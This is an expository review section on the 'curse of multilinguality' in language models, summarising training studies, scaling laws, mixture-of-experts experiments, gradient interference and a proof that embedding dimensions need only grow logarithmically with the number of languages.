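Larger changes seem to happen during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Zeng and colleagues found that the sets of neurons most characteristic of each language in BLOOM shrank during training and became more concentrated in the first layers. Their method selects neurons that respond similarly to different texts in one language, which may be why it finds early neurons in BLOOM that LAPE misses. The location of these neurons therefore depends partly on the stage of training, but there is only weak evidence that later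 training moves them far. The differences between LLaMA-2, BLOOM and Llama-3.1 are much larger than any that Zhang and colleagues found within one model. Applying LAPE to the original and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, with the same texts, would show how much instruction tuning contributes to these differences.

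## Training runs that vary the number of languages

Riemenschneider and Frank see limited capacity as a reason for languages to share neurons. The curse of multilinguality is the claim that this limit makes a model of fixed size worse at each language as its developers add more languages. To measure the effect, researchers train many models on different numbers of languages. Their results depend heavily on how much text each language gets.

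### Two ways to add languages

Suppose a developer has trained a model on 100 billion tokens, split evenly among 10 languages, and now wants to train a new one on 20 languages. With *fixed total data*, the new model also trains on 100 billion tokens, so each language's share falls from 10 billion to 5 billion. With *fixed data per language*, each language still has 10 billion tokens, so the total grows to 200 billion.

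If the total amount of training data is fixed, adding languages would probably make the model worse at the original ones even if it had unlimited capacity, because it sees less text in each of them. Fixing the amount of data per language removes this effect and shows whether the new languages themselves harm performance. It also doubles the training cost, so a developer on a fixed budget may still face the larger drop in performance.

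In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of English in two ways, using models with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 30 languages. When they held the total at 100 billion tokens, the average loss on the other languages stayed about level until English made up roughly 40% of the text, and then rose. When they instead kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, the loss hardly changed, even with English at 60% of the text. In these runs, English raised the loss on other languages mainly by replacing text in those languages.

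### The experiment that named the curse

The term comes from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), by Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues at Facebook. They trained versions of one masked-word model on Wikipedia text in 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. Every version included English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu, the seven languages in which they tested the models on the sentence-pair task XNLI.

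Increasing the number of training languages from 7 to 15 improved accuracy, especially in Swahili and Urdu, which are *low-resource* languages (ones with little training text). Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all the test languages. The average was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. Guessing would score 33%, so the margin above chance was about a tenth smaller with 100 languages than with 7.

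Making the model larger recovered part of the lost performance. Conneau and colleagues widened its vectors from 768 numbers to 960 for 30 languages and to 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still performed worse. They attributed this to the vocabulary, which stayed at 150,000 tokens regardless of the number of languages.

The experiment kept each language's collection of text the same, but not necessarily the amount of training on it. Every training batch drew from all the languages, so adding languages meant less training on each one unless the researchers also lengthened the run. The 4.1-point drop may therefore reflect both less training in each language and competition for parameters.

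How much accuracy a model loses by covering several languages also depends on the comparison. Seven single-language models trained on Wikipedia averaged 73.4% on XNLI, against 71.8% for the 7-language model. The multilingual model was 5.3 points worse in German but 5.0 points better in Urdu. It was trained on the task only with English examples, while each single-language model was trained on examples in its own language. When trained on translated examples in several languages, the multilingual model averaged 76.3%, higher than the single-language models. The final model, XLM-R, covered 100 languages with 550 million parameters and came within one point of RoBERTa, a strong English-only model, on a set of English tests.

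### Gains with little text, losses with plenty

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained 1,989 single-language models and 8,454 multilingual ones to test 252 languages. They used 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of text in each tested language, depending on how much was available. They trained the multilingual models on the same text in the tested language, plus 10 million to 1 billion tokens from ten other languages. They also split the tested language's text into tokens the same way in both kinds of model, so that a change in vocabulary could not affect the comparison.

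The results are expressed as equivalent amounts of text. If a multilingual model trained on 1 million tokens of a language predicts text in that language as well as a single-language model trained on 1.2 million, the other languages helped as much as 20% more text in that language would have.

The largest gain, 33%, came in the largest models (about 45 million parameters) when the target language had 1 million tokens and the researchers added 100 million from similar languages. The gain fell to 22% when they added 1 billion tokens, and adding 10 million made almost no difference.

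For languages with 1 billion tokens of training text, adding another billion tokens from other languages always made the models worse at the target language. The loss was equivalent to removing 63% of the target language's text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest. Chang and colleagues conclude that the models were probably running out of capacity.

The loss looks larger in these percentages than it would as a change in perplexity. A small model gains little from more text once it has plenty, so even a slight fall in performance is equivalent to losing a great deal of text. This effect is strongest in the smallest models, which may explain part of the gap between 88% and 63%.

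Training with similar languages helped low-resource languages more than training with dissimilar ones (33% against 22% in the best case), but it did slightly more harm to languages with plenty of text. Similar grammar mattered most, explaining 24.2% of the variation in performance among low-resource languages. Adding geographic closeness and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26.4%.

Chang and colleagues always added ten languages, so they measured the effect of adding more foreign text, not more languages. Their models were also tiny by current standards. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), an account of training a model with 1.5 billion parameters, likewise reports that a model trained on the same amount of English text is worse when its training also includes other languages.

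### A scaling law for adding languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, carried out 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For 120 of these runs, they used 12 mixtures of between 4 and 50 languages, with equal amounts of text in each language. They then fitted a formula for the loss on a target language:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D_t^β

Here K is the number of training languages, N is the number of parameters and D_t is the number of training tokens in the target language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters and shrinks as N grows. The third is the extra loss from limited text and shrinks as D_t grows. A, B, α and β are fitted positive constants. With one language, K^φ and K^ψ both equal 1, and the formula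 becomes a standard scaling law for single-language models.

The exponents φ and ψ describe how adding languages affects a model's loss. Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11, so adding languages increases the part of the loss due to limited parameters. They also found ψ = −0.04, so adding languages slightly reduces the part due to limited text, which is a sign of transfer between languages.

The formula also shows how much the two designs differ. With equal amounts of text in each language, D_t is the total divided by K, so under fixed total data the third term grows in proportion to K^(ψ+β). The exponents in the paper's worked example imply that α is about 0.45 and β about 0.15. Quadrupling the number of languages without enlarging the model then has these effects:

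| Design | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data per language | +16% | −5% |
| Fixed total data | +16% | +16% |

Longpre and colleagues compare the measured loss of multilingual models with that of single-language models of the same size, trained on the same total number of tokens. The multilingual models' extra loss rises steadily with the number of languages, but part of it comes from each language having less training text.

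By these figures, when the data per language is fixed, adding languages hurts a model if limited parameters cause more than about a quarter of the avoidable loss, and helps if they cause less. Adding languages should therefore help a model that has little text in a given language and hurt a small model that has plenty, as Chang and colleagues found.

In another *ATLAS* experiment, Longpre and colleagues continued training a 2-billion-parameter multilingual model on a single language and compared it with a new model trained on that language from the start. The multilingual model was ahead at first, but the new one overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers do not establish why the early advantage disappeared.

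### What four times as many languages costs

The formula can also show how much larger a model and its training data must be to cover more languages without getting worse at the original ones. If the number of languages grows by a factor r, the cheapest solution restores each kind of loss to its earlier size:

- parameters grow by r^(φ/α)
- tokens per language change by r^(ψ/β)
- total tokens grow by r^(1+ψ/β)

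Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times total tokens, so it grows by r^(1+φ/α+ψ/β), which Longpre and colleagues calculate as r^0.97. For four times as many languages, this gives:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 1 | 4 |
| Parameters | 1 | 1.40 |
| Tokens per language | 1 | 0.68 |
| Total tokens | 1 | 2.74 |
| Training compute | 1 | 3.84 |
| Compute per language | 1 | 0.96 |

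When the number of languages quadruples, each language needs 32% less text because it benefits from text in the others. The total amount of text still grows by a factor of 2.74.

Most of the additional compute comes from training on more text. Training the original model on 2.74 times as much text would add 1.74 times the original compute, and making the model 1.4 times as large adds another 1.10 times. The compute used on the original languages falls by 4%, because the reduction in their text slightly more than offsets the increase in model size.

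These figures suggest that the curse is mild. Training four separate models of the original size, each on a quarter of the languages, would take 4 units of compute, slightly more than training one shared model. However, the shared model needs 40% more parameters than each separate model, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

The calculation assumes equal amounts of text in every language and ignores the effect of repeating text in languages that have too little of it. It also treats all languages alike, but most of the smaller mixtures contained only widely used languages, while the 50-language mixture added languages such as Bambara, Ewe and Samoan. The choice of languages may therefore explain some of the effect that the formula attributes to their number.

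Developers rarely give every language the same amount of text, and when the amounts differ, the number of languages can matter much less. Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages, and English always had 40 billion of the 100 billion tokens. When they gave the other languages text in proportion to what was available, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When they gave smaller languages a larger share, English loss rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400, an increase of about 3% in perplexity.

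The other languages showed a similar contrast. Their loss stayed stable as the researchers added more languages with proportional shares, but rose by up to about 0.1 when small languages got larger shares. Part of this rise came from keeping the total amount of data fixed. Loss rose less when the languages already in the mixture kept the same amount of text. Under proportional shares, the last few hundred languages contribute very little text, so going from 25 to 400 languages changes the mixture much less than the same step would in *ATLAS*.

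### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues also measured how pairs of languages affect each other. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of a target language and recorded its loss. They then trained a second model on equal amounts of the target language and another language, and counted the total tokens it needed to reach the same loss:

transfer score = 2 − (total tokens for the bilingual model / 42 billion)

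A score of 0 means the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, so the other language neither helped nor hurt. A positive score means the model needed fewer tokens, and a negative score means it needed more.

The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. A score of −0.23 means the bilingual model needed about 12% more text in the target language than the single-language model, and −0.39 means about 20% more. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese did help each other, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 target languages. But help was often one-sided, and across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much it was helped in return.

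The researchers measured only about 80 to 90 of the 1,444 scores directly. They estimated the rest from how a multilingual model's loss on each language changed when they trained it further on another. In tests on the measured pairs, these estimates explained 85% of the variation in scores.

In *ATLAS*, similar languages are better training partners even with 42 billion tokens, and script matters more than language family. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found that similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones when the target language had plenty of text, and that shared vocabulary added little once they had accounted for grammar. The *ATLAS* models are over 40 times as large as theirs, but neither study shows whether size explains the difference.

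Longpre and colleagues used the scores in a second scaling law, which predicts the loss for any mixture of languages. It replaces the amount of target-language text with an effective amount:

D_eff = D_t + Σ τᵢ Dᵢ + τ_other D_other

Each weight τ is how much a token in another language is worth compared with one in the target language. Three languages get their own weights and the rest share one. The full version also counts repeated text for less. On held-out mixtures, the law explained 66% of the variation in loss when all other languages shared one weight, and 82% when three had their own. The number of languages and the amount of text are therefore not enough to predict the effect of a mixture.

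Most pair scores are negative, even though ψ is also negative, which indicates that languages help each other. This may be because a pair score combines both effects in the first law. Going from one language to two raises the loss from limited parameters by about 8% and lowers the loss from limited text by about 3%, so the score can be negative even when transfer occurs. Consistent with this explanation, the scores of interfering pairs move closer to zero in larger models.

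However, limited parameters would have to cause about 35% to 40% of the avoidable loss in the 2-billion-parameter model to produce the average scores, well above the 24% or so that the law implies for a model that makes the best use of its compute. The choice of languages may also contribute. The pairs include Urdu and Pashto, which score badly with every partner, while a mixture of many languages is more likely to include a helpful one. Longpre and colleagues do not test these explanations, and none of the other training studies settles the question.

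### Pictures of text and misspelled words

Two recent studies tested for the curse of multilinguality in unusual models. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) studied models that read text as images, so they have no vocabulary for languages to share. They began with English, Hindi, Traditional Chinese and Ukrainian, then trained models with 8 and 16 languages. Each language had about 7.5 billion image patches. They also enlarged the training batches as they added languages, so every model saw each language's text about 4.3 times.

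An 86-million-parameter model trained on 16 languages did worse on the original four languages than one trained on only those four, across all five sets of tests. The curse of multilinguality can therefore occur even when the data and training for each language are not reduced and the vocabulary is not crowded. Increasing the 16-language model to 307 million parameters more than made up for the loss. Adding four languages in the Latin script, which was already in the training data, lowered performance about as much as adding four in new scripts.

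In the 86-million-parameter models, the final-layer representations of translations among the original four languages also became harder to tell apart from those of sentences with other meanings as the number of languages grew.

Kesen and colleagues also compared the multilingual models with an English-only one. On English tests, the English-only model averaged 78.7 and the smaller 16-language model averaged 73.3. This gap overstates the curse of multilinguality because the English-only model trained on four times as much English. The comparison between 4 and 16 languages is fairer, but it relies on one pretrained model for each mixture. The batch size and learning rate also changed along with the number of languages.

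Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, studied a much smaller task: turning informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard ones. The model had only 1.49 million parameters and no previous training. Rahbar trained it on random combinations of 1 to 12 datasets, most of them in a single language, and measured how much it improved on leaving the text unchanged:

score = (accuracy − accuracy of copying) / (1 − accuracy of copying)

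A perfect model scores 1, and one that does more harm than good scores below 0. The average score across ten of the datasets was 0.312 for a language trained alone, 0.316 with one other language and 0.191 with all twelve together, 40% below the peak. The English score fell from 0.384 alone to 0.088. When Rahbar instead held the total amount of data fixed, the average fell by 52%.

Spanish and Italian, which Rahbar left out of this average, scored below zero throughout, but they scored higher when trained with other languages than alone. They had the fewest examples of words that needed changing, so this again fits the pattern of gains where data is scarce. Including them makes the overall decline 45%.

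The 40% figure comes from runs in which each language kept all its data but still received less training as languages were added. Rahbar limited every run to 8,000 steps of 256 words, enough for up to 58 passes through the English data alone but only about 7 through all twelve datasets together. Rahbar acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of less training per language from competition for parameters or interference between languages. The pixel models provide cleaner evidence that adding languages can do harm by itself, because they kept the number of passes constant.

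## Does competition for capacity explain the curse?

The usual explanation for the curse of multilinguality is that languages compete for a model's limited capacity. Experiments that varied the number of languages fit this explanation, but many also changed the amount of training or each language's share of the vocabulary. A better test is to give a model more capacity, see whether the drop in performance shrinks, and then check whether something else could have caused the drop.

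### What the capacity account predicts

On the capacity account, each language needs some parameters that are of little use to the others, such as those that store its words and grammar. When developers add languages to a model with N parameters, each language gets fewer of its own, or has to rely on parameters that also serve other languages and suit it less well. Its loss then rises even if the amount of its own training text, D_t, stays the same. The penalty for going from K₁ to K₂ languages is

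penalty = L(N, D_t, K₂) − L(N, D_t, K₁)

If the account is right, this penalty should shrink as the model grows. Extra parameters should therefore lower the loss more when there are many languages than when there are few. A lower loss alone wouldn't support the account, because larger models have a lower loss with any number of languages. The penalty should also grow during training, because early on the model is limited mainly by how little text it has been trained on. Finally, the penalty should be larger when there is more to learn about the other languages.

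The curse could have several other explanations. Each language may simply get less text, or the added text may be of poor quality. Training on one language may undo what the model learned from another, even if the model has room for both. A vocabulary that covers many languages may also split words into awkward pieces.

### Adding capacity with experts

Some developers have tried to avoid the curse by giving languages their own parameters. X-MOD (Pfeiffer et al., 2022) adds separate modules for each language to a shared model. X-ELM (Blevins et al., 2024) trains separate models on subsets of the languages. Both designs require developers to decide in advance which languages get which capacity.

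Mixture-of-experts models learn this division during training. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used them to test whether extra capacity reduces the performance lost with each added language. They trained 64 models, one for each combination of four sizes (93 to 590 million active parameters), four numbers of experts (1, 4, 16 and 32) and four numbers of languages (1, 12, 50 and 200). Adding experts increases the number of stored parameters but hardly changes the computation per token, because each token goes to only one expert per layer. The models with 32 experts store 7 to 17 times as many parameters as those with one.

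To measure the penalty, they compared the same languages in models with the same number of active parameters, after the models had read equal amounts of text in each of those languages. All the models use one vocabulary, so crowding of the vocabulary can't explain the differences. These are the average penalties in nats:

| Experts | 1 to 12 languages | 12 to 50 | 50 to 200 | 12 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
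| 1 | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.065 |
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.007 | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 0.042 | −0.003 | −0.005 | 0.014 |

Going from 12 to 200 languages raises perplexity by about 8% in a model with one expert and by about 1.4% in a model with 32. Measured in nats, the penalty is 83% smaller with 32 experts. When Dag and colleagues repeated the comparison at one model size with different random seeds, the reduction was between 66% and 84%. With other sets of 12 languages, it was between 77% and 93%.

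The penalty also changes during training as the capacity account predicts. In the largest models, training on 200 languages at first gives a lower loss on the original 12 than training on those 12 alone. Later the loss becomes higher, and with 32 experts this reversal takes about 2.7 times as much computation to appear.

However, the comparison varies the total amount of training text as well as the number of languages. The 200-language models draw on each of the original 12 languages 3.4 times less often, so they need 3.4 times as much text in total to train on the same amount of each. For every token in the original languages, they also train on about 2.4 tokens in the new ones. The penalty may come from this additional text, regardless of how many languages it is in.

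The results are less clear on multiple-choice tests. On two tests in which the model picks the right continuation of a text, adding experts improved accuracy less with 200 languages than with 12. These comparisons held the total amount of training text fixed, so the 200-language models were trained on less text in each language. Most scores were also not far above chance.

### The languages that still lose

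An average penalty near zero can hide losses in individual languages. Dag and colleagues grouped the 50 languages in their middle set by how much text is available, then measured the penalty for going from 50 to 200 languages:

| Text available | Languages | 1 expert | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 0.046 | 0.006 |
| Medium | 6 | 0.023 | −0.015 |
| Low | 16 | 0.022 | −0.018 |
| Unknown | 8 | 0.048 | 0.003 |

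With 32 experts, languages with little or moderate amounts of text improve on average when the 150 new languages are added, while those with a lot of text still get slightly worse. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in much smaller models without experts.

The researchers also asked how much more computation a 200-language model needs to match a particular 50-language one. Both models had 190 million active parameters and 32 experts. Training on as much text in each of the original 50 languages takes 1.75 times the computation. At 1.92 times, the average loss on those languages matches that of the 50-language model, but 32 of the 50 are still worse off, including some with plenty of text and some with little. At 2.32 times, the 200-language model matches or beats the original on all 50. Most of the additional computation therefore goes to training on more text, and the rest depends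 on whether developers want to maintain average performance or performance in every language.

### More room or fewer conflicts?

Experts could reduce the penalty by letting the model store more and by letting training on one language change parameters that another language doesn't use.

Training works by computing a *gradient*, which gives the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and then taking a small step the opposite way. Suppose the gradients for languages A and B are g_A and g_B, and the model takes a step of size η to improve on A. The loss on B then changes by approximately

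−η (g_A · g_B)

If the dot product is positive, the step also helps B. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the step makes B worse.

Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020) measured these conflicts in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, using small masked-word models that were each trained on English and one other language. Early in training, English gradients had a negative cosine similarity with both Arabic and French gradients, and the conflict was stronger for Arabic. Gradients from two batches of English had a positive cosine similarity.

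They then changed the architecture. *Adapters* are small extra layers inserted into the network, and the researchers gave the two languages either one shared set or a set each. In another version, each language had its own feed-forward layers. The first three columns of scores below are for models fine-tuned and tested in the same language, averaged over up to six languages other than English. The last is for models fine-tuned on English and tested in the other languages:

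| Model | Finding names | Parts of speech | Answering questions | Finding names, trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 86.9 | 91.4 | 62.0 | |
| Two languages, everything shared | 84.7 | 88.4 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| With shared adapters | 84.8 | 88.5 | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| With separate adapters | 85.0 | 89.6 | 59.6 | 57.0 |
| With separate adapters, trained to help both languages | 86.1 | 90.3 | 61.4 | 61.5 |
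| With separate feed-forward layers | 86.5 | 90.5 | 60.9 | 13.8 |

The gap between the first two rows probably overstates the competition for parameters. The two-language models had the same number of training steps and vocabulary size as the one-language models, so each language got fewer steps and a smaller share of the vocabulary. The two-language models are easier to compare with each other.

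Giving each language its own feed-forward layers recovers between two-thirds and four-fifths of the gap, but almost eliminates transfer from English. This would be expected if transfer depends on neurons that respond to the same concept in both languages, because here the two languages share no feed-forward neurons. Any remedy that divides the whole network by language risks losing transfer too.

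The fifth row is the best evidence that size isn't the whole problem. These models have exactly as many parameters as those in the fourth row, but Wang and colleagues trained each language's adapters so that the next update to the shared parameters would lower the loss on both languages. Scores rose in every column, so part of the damage comes from how the model learns and can be repaired without adding parameters.

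Another of their experiments is evidence against a simple shortage of storage. They cut the French training text from about 16 million sentences to 100,000, and the Russian from 13 million to 100,000. The models then had much less to learn about the second language, but their English scores barely changed. The English score for finding names, for instance, went from 78.6 to 78.4 with French and from 75.8 to 75.9 with Russian. This may be because the models used the spare capacity to memorise the repeated sentences.

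But how often gradients conflict doesn't reliably predict which model will do better. *Data-Efficient Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks* (2022) reports that one training method gave better results on average than another even though its gradients conflicted 13% more often. The paper's best models, which used a different subnetwork for each language, did have fewer conflicts than comparable models without subnetworks.

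Introducing languages in stages doesn't help either. Foroutan and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on four schedules. One mixed all the languages from the start, while the others began with English alone or with a few widely used languages. Each time they added languages, the loss on the earlier ones rose temporarily, then fell back. All four schedules ended with about the same loss on most languages. They conclude that interference is a basic result of fixed capacity, but the experiment only shows that these schedules don't remove it.

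For mixture-of-experts models, the evidence is still inconclusive. Dag and colleagues found no consistent link between how much extra experts help and how strongly the choice of expert depends on language. We would expect such a link if experts helped mainly by separating languages. Going from 12 to 200 languages made the choice of expert depend more on language at one of the four model sizes and less at the other three. In three runs that differed only in their random seed, doubling the experts from 16 to 32 always helped more with 200 languages than with 12, by between 0.022 and 0.028 nats. The corresponding change in how strongly the choice of expert depended on language was positive in one run and negative in two.

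This makes a strict division by language unlikely, but experts could still prevent conflicts by separating topics or kinds of word. Comparing models that store the same number of parameters might help distinguish the effect of storage from that of separation. In one comparison, both models store about 380 million parameters and use the same total computation. The better model has 190 million active parameters and 4 experts with 12 languages, but 93 million active parameters and 16 experts with 200 languages.

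Storage alone can't explain that reversal, but the reversal doesn't prove that separation matters either. The model with fewer active parameters needs less computation per token, so it was trained on about twice as much text with the same total computation. More text is especially useful when it is divided among 200 languages. A clearer test would also hold the text per language fixed and change only how the parameters are divided.

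### How much other text, not how many languages

If languages compete for capacity, each new one should take up part of the model. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, tested this with models that translate from English. They trained on 15.2 million English–Spanish sentence pairs and another 15.2 million pairs that were all in one other language, split among four, or split among 14.

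Spreading the other text over more languages did no harm. It helped slightly when Spanish had little text, and made almost no difference when Spanish had all its text and the model was large. This suggests that the competition Spanish faces depends on the amount of other text and hardly at all on the number of languages.

The size of the model mattered much more. Shaham and colleagues measured interference by comparing the multilingual model with one trained only on the language pair in question:

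score = (loss of two-language model − loss of multilingual model) / loss of two-language model

A negative score means interference, and a positive score means the other languages helped. When Spanish made up a fifth of the training examples, interference was severe in models with 11 million and 44 million parameters. The interference disappeared at 176 million parameters, and at 704 million the other languages clearly helped. The largest model did over 10% better on Spanish when it trained on 3.8 million Spanish pairs and 32 times as many pairs in other languages.

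The results also depended on the ratio of parameters to text. Other text stopped helping and began to hurt at the same proportion in a model with 176 million parameters and 15.2 million Spanish pairs as in one with a quarter of each. This supports the capacity account if capacity means the amount of text a model can hold rather than the number of languages.

Interference was much weaker in translation into English. It appeared only in the smallest model, and only when there was far more text than the model had capacity to learn. These models had to read many languages but write just one. The contrast fits the evidence from neurons and experts that the late layers play a large part in producing a particular language. It may also have a simpler cause, because every added language pair gives the model more training in writing English.

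Some of the curse in earlier translation models may come from poor settings. Developers often use a *temperature*, T, to give small languages a larger share of training:

share of a language ∝ (amount of its text)^(1/T)

Suppose one language has 100 times as much text as another. It gets 99% of the training examples with T = 1, but only about 72% with T = 5, a common choice. Shaham and colleagues found that setting T to 1 or 2 often worked better in their larger models, for languages with little text as well as those with plenty.

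How developers divide the text can also matter more than how many languages there are. In the models that Foroutan and colleagues trained on up to 400 languages, always with the same amount of English, the average scores on English tests were:

| Languages besides English | Proportional shares | Larger shares for small languages |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 400 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

Going from 25 to 400 languages changes the scores by about a point or less, within the margin of error, while changing the shares lowers them by about seven points. The researchers think English does better with proportional shares because the model reads more German, French and other related languages. But the two 25-language models have almost identical English losses, so any such benefit doesn't show up in how well they predict English text.

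They describe two different problems. When languages get proportional shares of the training text, the model can absorb only a limited amount of it, as would a model trained on one language. When small languages get larger shares, the model trains on more low-quality text. They did not test the second idea by retraining on cleaned text. *Insights from Multilingual Curation* (2026) reports that carefully selecting training text reduces interference between languages, based on experiments with pairs of languages and on larger training runs.

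*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, by He, Benhaim and colleagues, makes the stronger proposal that the loss on a family of languages depends only on that family's own share of the training text. This can be a good approximation over a limited range, but it doesn't seem to hold for many more languages. Dag and colleagues fitted an adapted version of this law to their runs with up to 50 languages and used it to predict the runs with 200. Its typical error was 1.54 nats, compared with 0.04 for their own law. A version of the *ATLAS* law that includes the number of languages also extrapolated poorly, with an error of 0.63 nats.

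The number of languages still adds some information. When Dag and colleagues added it to a version of their law that already included model size, experts and text per language, the average error on held-out runs fell from 0.044 to 0.037. But in their data, the number of languages rises with the amount of text in other languages, so it may partly be a proxy for that amount.

### Which languages interfere with each other?

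If languages compete because they need different parameters, related languages should interfere less. In *Interference Matrix*, Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a separate two-layer masked-word model on every pair of 83 languages, with a million sentences per language. They compared each language's loss in these models with its loss in a model trained on that language alone.

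Nearly every language did worse when paired with another. The only exception was Bosnian, which improved slightly when paired with Croatian. The effects were often one-sided. Welsh, for example, did much worse when paired with other languages but had little effect on them. Languages that share a script interfered less with each other, but belonging to the same family made no clear difference.

These results probably exaggerate the interference, because all the models trained for 10,000 steps and a model with two languages may have seen only about half as much of each as a model with one. The differences between partner languages are more informative, because every pair had the same amount of training. These differences also appeared in models with 24 layers. On a test of recognising what a user wants, a model trained only on Greek scored 45.8%. Adding a language that had interfered mildly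 in the small models lowered the score to 42.7% on average, and adding one that had been harmful lowered it to 40.2%.

The capacity account is compatible with one-sided effects, since some languages may need more parameters than others. The weak effect of language family is harder to explain, because related languages share more words and grammar. The two-layer models may have been too small to learn much that related languages could share. Text quality could also contribute, because low-resource languages both harmed other languages more and were harmed more, even though every language had the same number of sentences.

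Similarity between languages seems to matter most when a language has little text of its own. In the translation experiments of Shaham and colleagues, French helped Spanish more than Chinese did when Spanish had 118,000 sentence pairs, but the difference almost vanished at 15.2 million. Foroutan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on Slavic languages with either English or Russian as the main language. The two worked about equally well until the main language took up more than half of the text, leaving little for the others. Russian was then slightly better. Combining English and Russian worked best.

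### Split words and crowded vectors

In *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, Trott and Rivière (2026) looked for signs of limited capacity inside trained models. They tested how well 20 models trained on English or Spanish, and four multilingual models of the same types, told apart the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". People had rated how related the two uses of each word were, and the researchers measured how well the distance between a model's vectors for the two uses predicted these ratings.

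The multilingual models did worse even after the researchers accounted for size. Three possible reasons are that their vectors were spread over fewer directions, that they attended less to the word that settles the meaning, and that their vocabularies split words into more tokens. The researchers found the differences in vectors and tokens, but attention was lower only in Spanish. Once their statistical model included all three measures, knowing whether a language model was multilingual no longer improved its predictions of performance.

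That result is weaker than it sounds. One of the three measures was attention to the helpful word, but more of that attention went with worse performance, so the lower attention in Spanish can't explain why multilingual models do worse. The study also covers only four multilingual models, and none of its comparisons isolates a single factor, as Trott and Rivière acknowledge.

Split words may well contribute to the curse in ordinary models, but the curse can occur without them. Kesen and colleagues' pixel models have no vocabulary, and they still got worse as languages were added.

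### How many dimensions do 7,000 languages need?

Multilingual models don't have to run out of dimensions, even though their vectors have been found to be less spread out. In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of dimensions a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages.

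They first define a perfect multilingual space. Concepts must have the same order of similarity in every language, so if "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in English, the same must hold for their German translations. A word must also be closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept, in any language. Finally, any two vectors must be at least a fixed distance apart, which rules out the trivial solution of giving all translations the same vector.

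Their construction puts the concept and the language in separate dimensions. If z is a vector for concept c and u is a vector for language ℓ, both of length 1, the word's vector is

x = (z, u) / √2

This is a version of the concept plus language offset that researchers have found in real models. The cosine between two words is then the average of the cosine between their concepts and the cosine between their languages. Suppose the cosine is 0.8 between the concepts of a dog and a cat and 0.95 between the vectors for English and French:

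| Words | Concepts | Languages | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, chien | 1 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| dog, cat | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| dog, chat | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.875 |

The translation is closest, as required. Within one language, the second number is always 1, so the order of similarity depends only on the concepts. Translations are always closest only if the cosine between any two languages is higher than the cosine between any two different concepts. The cosine between languages must also be below 1, or the languages would be indistinguishable.

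The remaining question is how many language vectors fit within these limits. Bafna and colleagues assume that any two different concepts have a cosine of at most 0.9 and require any two languages to have a cosine between 0.9 and 0.99. The angle between two language vectors must then be between about 8 and 26 degrees. This is like placing points on a small round patch of a sphere while keeping a minimum distance between them.

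When no more points fit on the patch, every spot on it is within the minimum distance of an existing point. Discs of that radius around the points therefore cover the patch, so at least as many points fit as the patch's area divided by a disc's area. With more dimensions, the patch grows relative to the discs. With these limits, each added dimension eventually multiplies the guaranteed number of languages by up to about 1.6. This growth is exponential, so the number of dimensions needed grows logarithmically with the number of languages.

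A similar argument shows that no other arrangement can do fundamentally better. Discs drawn around each point, with a radius of half the minimum distance, can't overlap, so their total area can't exceed that of the sphere. This sets an upper limit on the number of points, which also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

To get a figure, the researchers gave all the language vectors one large component in common, which keeps them close together, and chose the rest of each vector at random in 29 other dimensions. The chance that a given pair breaks the limits is about 3.3 in 100 million. Since 7,000 languages form 24.5 million pairs, the expected number of pairs that break the limits is 0.82. This is below 1, so at least one arrangement must have none. Thirty extra dimensions, less than 1% of the 4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B, are therefore enough for roughly all the world's languages.

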